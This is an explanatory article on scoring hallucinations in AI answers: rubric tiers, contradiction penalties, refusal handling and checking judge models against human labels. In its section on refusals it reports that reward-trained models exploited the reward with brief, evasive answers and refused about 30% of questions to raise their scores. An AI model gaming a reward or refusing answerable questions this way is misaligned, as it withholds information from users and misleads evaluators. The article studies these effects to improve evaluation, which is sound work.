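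Each rubric sorts its facts into three tiers. A correct answer must contain the Answer-Critical facts, Valuable facts noticeably improve it, and Context facts are useful background. Fixed rules then turn the rubric into separate checks for a judge model, an average of 15.2 per question.

Some questions, such as which traditional dishes contain a certain ingredient, have many good answers, none of them essential. GAMUT handles these with flexible lists. In an example with seven acceptable dishes, one Answer-Critical check requires at least two of them, and each of the seven also has its own check in the Valuable tier, so naming more of them earns some extra credit. A valid dish that isn't on the list doesn't change the score, whereas a reference-based precision score would count it as an error.

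Flexible lists appear in 86% of the rubrics. The 17% that describe a process, such as how an everyday object reached its modern form, include a check on the order of the steps. An ordinary claim-level check would miss an ordering error, because each step can still be true on its own.

For each check, the judge decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for one tier is:

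*s* = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

Here *s* is the tier's score, not the number of supported claims as before. *M* is the number of checks the answer meets, *P* the number it partly meets, *S* the number whose content it leaves out, and *C* the number it contradicts. The score runs from −1, when the answer contradicts every check, to 1, when it meets them all.

The three facts the user needs about Kell Point would all be Answer-Critical. The reply gives two correctly and contradicts the third:

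| How the reply treats the automation date | Calculation | Tier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right year | 3 / 3 | 1.00 |
| Gives only the right decade | (2 + 0.5) / 3 | 0.83 |
| Leaves out the date | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Gives the wrong year | (2 − 2) / (2 + 2) | 0.00 |

The wrong year wipes out the credit for the name and the height. Leaving out the date lowers the score by only a third, so the formula discourages guessing. If a model already has the other two facts right, guessing the date raises its expected score only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. With six checks in the tier, which is close to GAMUT's average for Answer-Critical facts, the threshold for guessing the last one is 71%. Under the FACTS rule, a model that can't pass without the date loses nothing by guessing it.

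The final GAMUT score is a weighted average of the tier scores, with weights of 0.6 for Answer-Critical, 0.3 for Valuable and 0.1 for Context. An answer that meets every Answer-Critical check and no others therefore scores 0.60, which Chen and colleagues intended as roughly a passing score. If a question has no checks in one tier, the other tiers share its weight.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, with 58.7%. This is 0.587 on the scale from −1 to 1, not the percentage of facts the model gave. It fully met 55.2% of the checks.

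| Model | GAMUT score | Checks met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 33.0 | 39.4% | 12.1% | 39.8% | 8.7% |

The penalty for contradictions makes a large difference to the scores. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL met almost the same share of checks, but Qwen3-VL contradicted nearly twice as many and scored 9.6 points lower. It also scored below GPT-4o, which met far fewer checks but was wrong less often. The penalty's factor of 2 is a choice, and whether the resulting order is right depends on the use. A user who verifies everything might prefer the model that supplies more facts.

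Chen and colleagues regraded all the answers with two other judges. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking as their main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with scores within 1.8 points. Qwen3-VL was more lenient and gave the top model 67.0. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the ranking is stable.

Chen and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't inflate its own score as a judge, and the results support this. But the same model also proposed the questions and drafted the rubrics, which people then revised. If the rubrics favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention, changing the judge wouldn't reveal it.

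GAMUT also has a weakness that FACTS partly avoids. Its judge checks only the facts in the rubric, so an invented detail about anything else doesn't lower the score. The gallery miscount and the cost of the automation would not change the lighthouse reply's score unless the rubric covered them. A GAMUT score measures completeness, so it needs to be read alongside support precision, which shows how much of the answer is made up.

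### Averaging answers or pooling claims

A test of a model covers many answers, and there are two common ways to combine their scores. One is to calculate support precision for each answer and take the average. The other is to pool the claims from all the answers and calculate it once. The choice can change which model comes first, as in this invented example:

| | Supported claims, answer 1 | Supported claims, answer 2 | Average over answers | All claims pooled |
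|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 2 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Model B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Averaging gives each answer equal weight, so one very short, safe answer raises Model A's score, whereas pooling gives each claim equal weight, so the longest answers affect the score most. An average suits a service whose users each read one answer. A pooled figure is better for extracting single claims, for example to fill a database. If the two figures are far apart, support precision probably varies with answer length, and a breakdown by length will show how.

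The order of the calculations matters for F1 too, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the long-answer part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues reported an average precision of 65.2, an average recall of 59.0 and an F1 of 58.5 for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model. The harmonic mean of the two averages is 61.9. The published F1 is lower because they calculated F1 for each prompt and then averaged. Both methods are legitimate, but readers comparing papers can easily mix them up.

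### Rewarding length with a fixed quota

A model can protect its support precision by writing little, and a list of needed facts corrects for this. But making such a list for every question is expensive. F1@K replaces the list with a quota of *K* supported claims:

recall@K = *s* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

As before, *s* is the number of supported claims. Bang and colleagues set *K* at 32 for paragraph-length or longer answers about Wikipedia topics. The quota prevents a model from getting a high score with one safe sentence, but it doesn't account for which facts the user needs.

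A quota of 32 gives absurd results for a short question. In the table below, the flawless reply, "This is Kell Point lighthouse, which is 31 metres tall and was automated in 1984", contains four claims. The padded reply adds ten trivial observations about the photo to the original.

| Reply | Supported claims | F1@4 | F1@10 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
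| Original | 4 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Padded | 14 of 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

With a quota of 32, the flawless reply scores barely higher than the original, and the padded one, which still has the wrong date, scores more than twice as high as either. *K* should therefore be close to the number of claims a good answer needs. If the questions in a test vary widely, no single value will suit them all, and lists of needed facts are worth the effort.

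The measure is still in use with the same quota. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses F1@32 to test whether signs of a model's uncertainty can identify bad answers, and in part of the analysis it counts any long answer scoring below 0.5 as an error. An answer with ten claims, all supported, would score 0.48 and count as an error. The study also tries other thresholds and includes answer length as a baseline to show whether an uncertainty signal predicts more than length alone does. A report of claim-level scores can also account for length by comparing models on answers of about the same length.

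If an answer passes only when every claim in it is correct, longer answers instead fail more often, even when their claims are just as reliable. For example, if each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time, and one with 15 claims passes 46% of the time.

### Refusals and empty answers

An answer such as "I don't know" has no claims, so its support precision is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Evaluators have to decide how to handle such answers, and their choice can change the results more than an improvement in the model would.

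Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, count a long answer as correct if it contains no wrong claims, so a refusal that makes no claims also counts as correct. They trained small text models by rewarding answers in which a judge found every claim supported. The table shows results for one of these models, Qwen3-4B, on 100 prompts from the FActScore biography test. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

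| Version of the model | Answers counted as correct | Correct share of pooled claims | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 28.7% | 16.6 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Trained on its final answers | 44.0% | 52.2% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Trained on its answers and summaries of its reasoning | 44.2% | 75.7% | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

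The share of correct answers rose from 5% to about 44%, but Wang and colleagues also found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions. If those refusals contained no claims and so counted as correct, only about 14% of the prompts received a biography without errors, which is a much smaller improvement on 5%. This estimate is rough because some refusals may have contained claims that failed. The other model, MiMo, refused about 20% of the questions, yet one of its trained versions had only 10% of its answers counted as correct.

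The two trained versions of Qwen have almost the same share of correct answers, but one gives more than twice as many correct claims as the other. Only the version trained with summaries of its reasoning gives more correct information than the untrained model.

On a different test, where the model answers from a supplied document, the same training raised the share of correct answers from 47.1% to 79.4%. But the average number of claims fell from 8.5 to 4.2, and correct claims fell from about 7.1 to 3.9. Wang and colleagues say models commonly exploit the reward by giving very brief, evasive answers. When they added a reward for writing more claims, answers got longer but accuracy fell on all three of their long-answer tests.

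Leaving refusals out of the score creates a different problem, because a model that refuses often can outrank one that answers every prompt. Bang and colleagues set refusals aside, report their rate, and then score the claims in the remaining answers. In their test, Llama 3.1 (8B) refused 22.7% of the prompts and had an F1@32 of 51.0, while Mistral Nemo refused none and had 47.8. If the averages cover only the answered prompts, as the procedure implies, counting each refusal as zero would lower Llama's score to 39.5 and put it behind Mistral Nemo.

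Three numbers describe the situation better than any single treatment of refusals. Bang and colleagues publish them for short factual questions:

| Model | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |

Both models are old, but their results show why the table needs all three columns. Llama 3.1 was safer when it answered, but GPT-4o gave the right answer far more often.

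Some refusals are correct. If the user had asked who designed the Kell Point lighthouse, the best answer would be that neither the photo nor the passage names the designer. But a reply that the passage doesn't give the automation date would be wrong, because it does. Martin and colleagues say that MiRAGE doesn't capture refusals, since confirming that a fact is missing from a large collection requires a nearly perfect search. With one photo and one passage, a judge can check a refusal like any other claim about the evidence. Evaluators should therefore count justified and unjustified refusals separately, and record whether each one covers all or part of the question.

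### What to publish with a score

A published score should let a reader work out what went into it and recalculate it under another rule. For the lighthouse reply, the record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | One photo and one passage, judged together |
| Definition of an error | Any claim that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support, even if it is true |
| Claims | 10, after removing duplicates |
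| Verdicts | 4 supported, 2 contradicted, 4 unsupported |
| Off-topic claims | 4 (1 supported, 1 contradicted, 2 unsupported) |
| Contradictions | The automation date (relevant) and the number of people on the gallery (off-topic) |
| Unsupported claims checked elsewhere | 3 true, 1 false |
| Needed facts | Identity and height correct, date wrong |
| Refusals | None |
| Main scores | Support precision 0.40 for all claims and 0.50 for relevant ones; coverage 0.67 |

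For a test with many answers, the report should also include the versions of the splitter and the judge, the number of answers, their average length, and whether the scores were averaged over answers or computed from pooled claims. If the score uses weights, a quota or a penalty for contradictions, the report should give their values and the reasons for choosing them.

The score also needs a margin of error, calculated by resampling whole answers. Errors in the same answer often share a cause, such as one misread plaque, so treating 1,000 claims from 100 answers as 1,000 independent observations would usually make the margin too small.

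## Testing the checker against people

People have to label some of the same claims the judge checked to find out whether it misread a photo or rejected a sound claim. Resampling answers can't reveal these errors, because it only shows how much a score depends on which questions were in the test.

### Drawing the sample

The sample that people check needs claims with every verdict. Reading only the flagged claims can reveal false alarms but not misses, which are among the claims that the checker accepted, usually a much larger group.

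Several people, ideally at least three, then label each claim independently. They should see the claim, the sentence it came from and all the evidence, but not the checker's verdict, which could sway them. They also need the same definition of an error that the judge uses. Claims they can't agree on should stay in the results as a separate group, since dropping them makes the test easier than real use.

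In this invented example, a checker has judged 2,000 claims, and people label 100 with each verdict:

| Checker's verdict | Claims in the full set | People say supported | People say contradicted | People say unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,600 | 92 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Contradicted | 100 | 20 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Unsupported | 300 | 35 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

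Each row has to be scaled up to its share of the full set before anyone calculates an error rate. Every claim in the top row stands for 16 claims in the full set, and every claim in the bottom row stands for three.

| People's label | Estimated claims | Missed | Flagged as the wrong type | Flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted (intrinsic) | 112 | 32 (29%) | 15 (13%) | 65 (58%) |
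| Unsupported (extrinsic) | 291 | 96 (33%) | 15 (5%) | 180 (62%) |

Without the scaling, the checker would seem to miss only 2 of 72 intrinsic errors, or 3%. The scaled estimate is ten times higher because most claims are in the accepted group. It is also very uncertain because it depends on two sampled claims, so any extra labelling should go to accepted claims first.

The checker also raises about 125 false alarms. They make up 20% of its "contradicted" flags and 35% of its "unsupported" flags, so the "contradicted" flags are more reliable. The false alarms and the 128 misses almost cancel out, so the checker's support precision of 80.0% is close to the 79.9% from the human labels.

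Agreement between the people needs the same breakdown. If 90% of claims are sound, two people who each flag a random 10% will agree on 82% of claims by chance. A chance-corrected measure such as kappa or alpha avoids this problem. The report should also show, for each type of error, how often a second person chose the same label as the first.

A sample of claims can't reveal errors in sentences that the splitter skipped, so people should also read some whole answers. A checker's own confidence also isn't a safe guide to which claims people need to read. In tests, *EAVer*, the text checker that searches the web when unsure, correctly judged 85.1% of claims when its confidence was high, 67.3% when it was medium and 80.4% when it was low.

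### False Support Rate

*EAVer* reports misses as a False Support Rate:

False Support Rate = unsupported claims that the checker marks as supported / all unsupported claims

A claim counts as unsupported if that is its reference label. The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of text answers whose claims people had labelled.

| Checker | False Support Rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 89.7% | 54.3 |
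| GPT-4.1, no search | 61.5% | 70.7 |
| FActScore's procedure | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 35.9% | 74.1 |

Before it was trained as a checker, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly nine out of ten unsupported claims. Even the best checker in the table accepted more than a third of them.

The False Support Rate should be read alongside a measure of false alarms. VeriFastScore and EAVer have almost the same rate, but their macro-F1 scores are nine points apart, which suggests that VeriFastScore rejects many more sound claims than EAVer.

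The False Support Rate also leaves out errors that the splitter loses, because the test matches the checker's claims to the reference claims by wording and scores only the matches. Suppose an answer set contains 100 unsupported claims and the splitter recovers 75. A False Support Rate of 40% means the judge accepts 30 of those 75. The 25 that the splitter lost never reach the judge, so 55 of the 100 errors get through.

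*EAVer* uses two labels, so its rate combines intrinsic and extrinsic errors. A check with three labels should calculate a separate rate for each type of error. In the invented example, the two rates are 29% and 33%.

### How accurate the FACTS judge is

Cheng and colleagues tested the FACTS Multimodal judge, which fails an answer if it leaves out essential facts or contains a contradiction. People marked each essential fact in the rubric as present or absent to assess coverage, and went through each response sentence by sentence to look for contradictions.

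| Measure | Too little coverage | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| Real failures that the judge caught | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Failure flags that were right | 64.6% | 63.4% |
| Sound cases that the judge wrongly flagged | 35.8% | 17.7% |

The last row is 100% minus the judge's published success rate on sound cases. The judge catches most contradictions, but more than a third of its contradiction flags are wrong.

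The share of wrong flags depends on how common contradictions are. The published figures imply that about 28% of the validation cases contained one. If the same error rates held for a more accurate model, a larger share of the flags would be false, as this calculation for 1,000 cases shows:

| Cases with a real contradiction | Real ones flagged | False alarms | All flags | Share of flags that are false |
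|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 392 | 89 | 480 (48%) | 18% |
| 280 (28%) | 219 | 127 | 347 (35%) | 37% |
| 100 (10%) | 78 | 159 | 238 (24%) | 67% |

A model that contradicted something in 10% of cases would therefore be flagged in about 24%, and two-thirds of those flags would be false. A fixed false-alarm rate distorts scores more as models improve.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Known error rates make it possible to correct the total. Let *p* be the true share of cases with a contradiction, *c* the share of real contradictions that the judge catches, and *f* the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags. The share it flags, *q*, is then:

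*q* = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives the standard correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

The FACTS judge flags 78.3% of the cases it should flag (*c* = 0.783) and 17.7% of the cases it shouldn't (*f* = 0.177). If it flags 23.8% of all cases, the corrected rate is (0.238 − 0.177) / (0.783 − 0.177), or about 10%.

Applied to the published results, the same formula would lower the share of GPT-5's answers with contradictions from 35.3% to 29% and raise Grok 4's share from 68.0% to 83%. Grok 4's share rises because, when contradictions are that common, the judge misses more of them than it falsely reports.

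These corrected figures are only as good as their assumptions:

- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the validation set.
- Both sets of figures count the same unit, either sentences or whole answers.
- The human labels are right.
- The judge flags real errors more often than sound cases. If the two rates are close, dividing by their difference greatly magnifies chance variation.

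Even with this judge, the correction widens a margin of error from 3 points to about 5, and uncertainty in the error rates would widen it further. The correction also doesn't show which flags are false.

The coverage results show that the first assumption can fail. In the validation, the judge accepted only 64.2% of responses with enough coverage, so a model whose answers all covered enough facts would be expected to score 64.2%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.4%, which the formula would correct to an impossible 109%. Chance may explain part of this, but the judge's error rates probably differ between the validation responses and Gemini 3 Pro's answers. A safer correction would estimate the error rates separately for each model, using a sample of that model's answers.

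It is also unclear whether the second assumption holds. People labelled contradictions by sentence, but the benchmark gives each answer one verdict, and Cheng and colleagues don't specify whether their error rates are per sentence or per answer. The implied 28% contradiction rate fits whole answers better, since the judge flags 35% to 78% of answers, depending on the model. But if the error rates are per sentence, applying them to whole answers would badly understate false alarms. At a rate of 17.7% per sentence, with independent errors, an answer with ten sound sentences would get at least one false flag 86% of the time.

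#### When the reference is the problem

Comparing a judge with human labels can't reveal a badly worded reference if the people and the judge both rely on it. In the FACTS example about a locomotive, the rubric's wording is that it "was introduced in 1949". The answer dates the model line to 1939 and the locomotive's construction to 1945, and the judge rejects both dates.

The verdict depends on the word "introduced". If the rubric's wording had been "entered service in 1949", neither date would contradict it. The answer might still be wrong or incomplete, but the judge would need a different reason to fail it.

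The coverage test wouldn't expose this problem, because a person who marks facts against the rubric would also find 1949 missing and agree with the judge. People validating a judge therefore need the original evidence as well as the rubric, and a label for facts whose wording allows more than one reading. Their results should count those cases separately from the judge's own errors.

### An audit of Gemini's video citations

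A large audit of a search system shows how much the choice of judge can matter. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) put 2,109 medical, economic and general questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to support its claims with YouTube videos. They kept claims of at least 60 characters that cited a single video, which left 11,943 claim-video pairs.

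Three models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, then judged whether each video supported its claim. They chose from seven categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | The claim is a fair summary or extract of the evidence. |
| Contradicted | The claim conflicts with the evidence. |
| Overstated | The claim exaggerates how certain or how general something is. |
| Understated | The claim significantly plays down the evidence. |
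| Unverifiable | The claim gives specific details found nowhere in the evidence. |
| Temporal mismatch | The claim refers to events after the video's upload date. |
| Emotion distortion | The claim misreads sarcasm or tone. |

All six categories below "supported" count as unsupported. The rates below are partly worked out from the published error counts and breakdowns.

| Domain | Pairs | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
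|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 7,084 | 3.8% | 3.7% | Between 12.2% and 18.7% |
| Economic | 779 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| General | 4,080 | 6.0% | 6.5% | 18.7% |

The unsupported rate ranges from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge and the domain. GPT-5.2 labels about three times as many of the same general claims unsupported as Gemini 3 Flash does.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello give each category as a share of a judge's flags. Converting those figures to shares of all general claims shows where the judges differ:

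| Category | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Overstated | 0.4% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Other unsupported | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The judges report similar rates of contradictions and unverifiable details. Almost all of the gap between them comes from overstatement, as when a treatment "may help" in the video but "helps" in the claim. An auditor could report 19%, or about 6% if they expected readers to tolerate overstatement. Publishing the categories separately lets readers decide whether to count overstatements.

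Unverifiable and overstated claims outnumbered contradictions in every domain and for every judge. The first two types together made up 65% to 94% of a judge's flags. An invented percentage or date is hard to notice because it makes a claim sound more precise, and checking it may require watching the whole video.

#### What the human checks show

Two annotators first labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. Each annotator's labels on their full sample were then compared with the judges' labels. Annotator 1's sample had 102 claims, including the original 49, and Annotator 2's had a separate 101. Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected roughly equal numbers of claims in each sample.

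| Judge | Agreement with Annotator 1 | Agreement with Annotator 2 | Misses, Annotator 2 | False alarms, Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0 of 46 | 5 of 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 1 of 46 | 5 of 55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 90.1% | 7 of 46 | 3 of 55 |

Gemini 3 Flash's zero misses are limited evidence of its accuracy because the sample contains only about 50 claims that it had accepted. Finding no errors in 50 claims is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. In the full audit, the judge accepted about 95% of the claims. If 6% of those were unsupported, the true unsupported rate would be roughly double the rate it reported.

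The samples also can't show whether GPT-5.2 is too strict. It flagged 12 claims that Annotator 1 considered supported, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think these were borderline cases of overstatement. But they report that GPT-5.2 raised at most two false alarms on 49 flagged claims with a human consensus. Checking only flagged claims would have hidden most of its disagreement with Annotator 1.

A better test would sample claims that GPT-5.2 rejected and the other two judges accepted, since those claims account for most of the difference in rates. At least two people would have to label each claim, because the result could otherwise depend on one person's tolerance for exaggeration.

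#### Judges that never saw the video

The judges in the main audit received each video's automatic transcript, title, description and upload date, but no frames. If a video showed a dose on a chart and nobody read it aloud, the judges could mark a correct claim about the dose as unverifiable.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello tested this on 1,028 pairs, half of them previously judged supported. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos as well as the text and got usable results for 997 pairs. The model judged 62.6% of these supported, compared with the original 50%. This was a net shift of about 125 claims from unsupported to supported, or about a quarter of those first judged unsupported. The model cited visual evidence in 16.0% of its decisions.

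Some of that shift may be ordinary inconsistency, since borderline claims can get a different verdict on a second reading and the paper reports no second text-only run for comparison. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also warn against using the sample's rates for the whole audit, because the sample was deliberately balanced. Even so, the result is a strong reason to call the main figures rates of claims without support in the *text* of a video, although most of the claims that failed the text check still failed with the video available.

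The paper lists other limits too. The audit can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an irrelevant video or misreported a relevant one. The three judges may also share biases, and one comes from the same family as the system under test. Family bias is a less likely explanation for the types of error because the pattern is consistent across judges, but all three could still make the same mistakes.

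### Results from tests of checkers

Three benchmarks require checkers to mark the exact words that are wrong: those in *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026). This is harder than judging a ready-made claim because the checker has to find the error as well as recognise it.

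| Test | Material | Best result | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHALO | 2,155 answers, including maths problems | 40.59% for a general model, nearly 13 points more for a trained detector | 0.79 on the quality of existing labels |
| DetailVerifyBench, real errors | 1,000 captions averaging over 200 words | 0.13 | No agreement figure |
| DetailVerifyBench, planted errors | Corrected captions with new errors added | 0.66 | No agreement figure |
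| SHROOM-Visions | About 4,800 test answers in four languages | 0.51 for overlap, 0.58 for correlation | 0.41 to 0.57 on whether an answer contains an error |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because each test has its own rule for a correct answer.

#### MHALO

Cai and colleagues count a marked passage as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with a human-marked one. The words common to both must make up at least half of all the words in either. Their score is then:

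F1-IoU = 2 × correct matches / (passages the checker marked + passages people marked)

In one example, people marked "cup" and "plate" as errors, and the checker marked only "a plate". That is close enough to "plate" to count as a match, so two of the three marked passages are matched, and the score is 2/3.

GPT-4o had the highest average score of the general models, 40.59%. HaloDet-4B, a much smaller model that Cai and colleagues trained for the task, scored nearly 13 points higher. Its training data was produced in a similar way to the test data, so its advantage could be smaller on unfamiliar answers. The general models are also old now.

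The agreement of 0.79 comes from three of the paper's authors, who reviewed 200 examples and judged whether the existing labels were good enough. It doesn't show how closely people would agree if they had to find errors from scratch, which is a harder task.

#### DetailVerifyBench

Wang and colleagues collected long captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for screenshots, nature photos, charts, film frames and posters. Annotators corrected the mistakes with as few changes as possible, and the differences between the two versions became the labels. The best checker on these real errors, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reached an F1 of 0.13 for individual words and word parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.12 and GPT-5.4 0.07.

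These captions contain 1,724 errors, fewer than two per caption, so a checker has to find a few wrong words among about 200. Misread text was the easiest kind of error to find, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 40% of the affected words. Spatial errors were the most common kind, and most models caught less than 15% of the words in them.

The scoring may make the results look worse than they are. The published F1 scores are lower than the harmonic means of the published precision and recall, which suggests that Wang and colleagues scored each caption and averaged the scores. About 37% of the captions contain no errors, and the paper's formula doesn't define recall for them. If those captions count as zero, a perfect checker would score about 0.63. Dividing 0.13 by 0.63 gives 0.21, which is still poor.

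Planted errors were much easier to find than real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on real errors and 0.66 on planted ones, even though another model had already removed the planted errors that it could detect without seeing the image. A test with planted errors can therefore badly overstate how many real errors a checker catches.

Planted errors are more useful for ranking checkers than for estimating their miss rates, which requires real answers. Checkers' rankings on real and planted errors had a correlation of 0.86, so someone choosing between checkers can start with planted errors. Mickus and colleagues found something similar with mistakes that people wrote on purpose. Ten judges' scores on these mistakes correlated at 0.71 to 0.92 with the judges' scores on answers from five models.

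The company that supplied the human labels for DetailVerifyBench received 17 yuan for each caption with errors and 12 yuan for each one without. Wang and colleagues chose the higher price to encourage careful checking, but it also rewards marking errors in correct captions. Annotators cross-checked each other's work, and each batch had to pass a 97% acceptance threshold. Neither safeguard shows how often independent annotators marked the same words.

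#### SHROOM-Visions

SHROOM-Visions used the dataset from Mickus and colleagues, in which three people marked anything the image didn't support. Twenty-seven teams took part. The best average overlap with the human markings was 0.51, where 1 means that the system and the people marked the same characters. The best average correlation between the error probability a system gave each character and the number of people who marked it was 0.58. When systems also had to name the type of error, the best correlation fell to 0.46.

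Part of the overlap score comes from answers in which nobody marked an error. These answers have no marked words to compare, so a system gets credit for them only if it also marked nothing. Depending on the language, between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test answers had no marked errors, so a system that never marked anything would score about 0.16 to 0.26. Harish submitted a paper to the task about this problem, titled "Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing". A report on a checker should therefore separate its results on error-free answers from its ability to find errors.

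The ranking is also uncertain. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test answers, the 95% range for the leading English system's rank ran from first to tenth. Small differences near the top of such a ranking are a poor reason to choose one checker over another.

### Errors in the human labels

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first in French, Italian and Chinese. The system combines five judges and keeps a marking if at least two of them agree. The paper also shows how uncertain the human labels were. Depending on the language, 80% to 86% of the characters labelled as hallucinated had been marked by only one of the three annotators.

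| Judges that flagged a character | Average number of people who marked it, out of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 2.07 |

The more judges flagged a character, the more people marked it on average, so disagreement among judges can help to locate doubtful passages. But most characters are in the top row, and multiplying each row's average by its number of characters shows that about 45% of all human markings fell on text that none of the five judges flagged. Some of these markings are on errors that every judge missed, and others were made by only one of the three people.

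Ehsan and colleagues also found questionable labels. Annotators had marked some correct descriptive details as errors because they accompanied a wrong one, and some correct place names because the image didn't display them. The place names may count as errors under the dataset's strict rule, although its instructions also allow inferences from landmarks. Whichever reading is right, a checker that accepted such a name would be counted as missing an error.

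People also disagree about the type of error. Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on type among answers that all three annotators considered hallucinated. It was 0.43 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.63 for mistakes that people had written on purpose, where 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators often confused inventions with misdescriptions. If people can't reliably separate two types, a checker's separate error rates for them will be unreliable too.

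Human mistakes can make a checker look worse than it is. Suppose it flags 100 claims and people confirm that 60 are errors. If a second reading shows that 15 of the other 40 were also errors, which the first readers missed, the share of correct flags rises from 60% to 75%. Human mistakes can also make a checker look better than it is, because an error that both it and the people missed counts as a correct verdict.

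Re-reading only the claims on which people and the checker disagree would favour the checker, because it can turn an apparent false alarm into a correct flag but can't uncover a mistake that both made. The second reading should also include a random sample of agreements, and the readers shouldn't know which claims came from which group.
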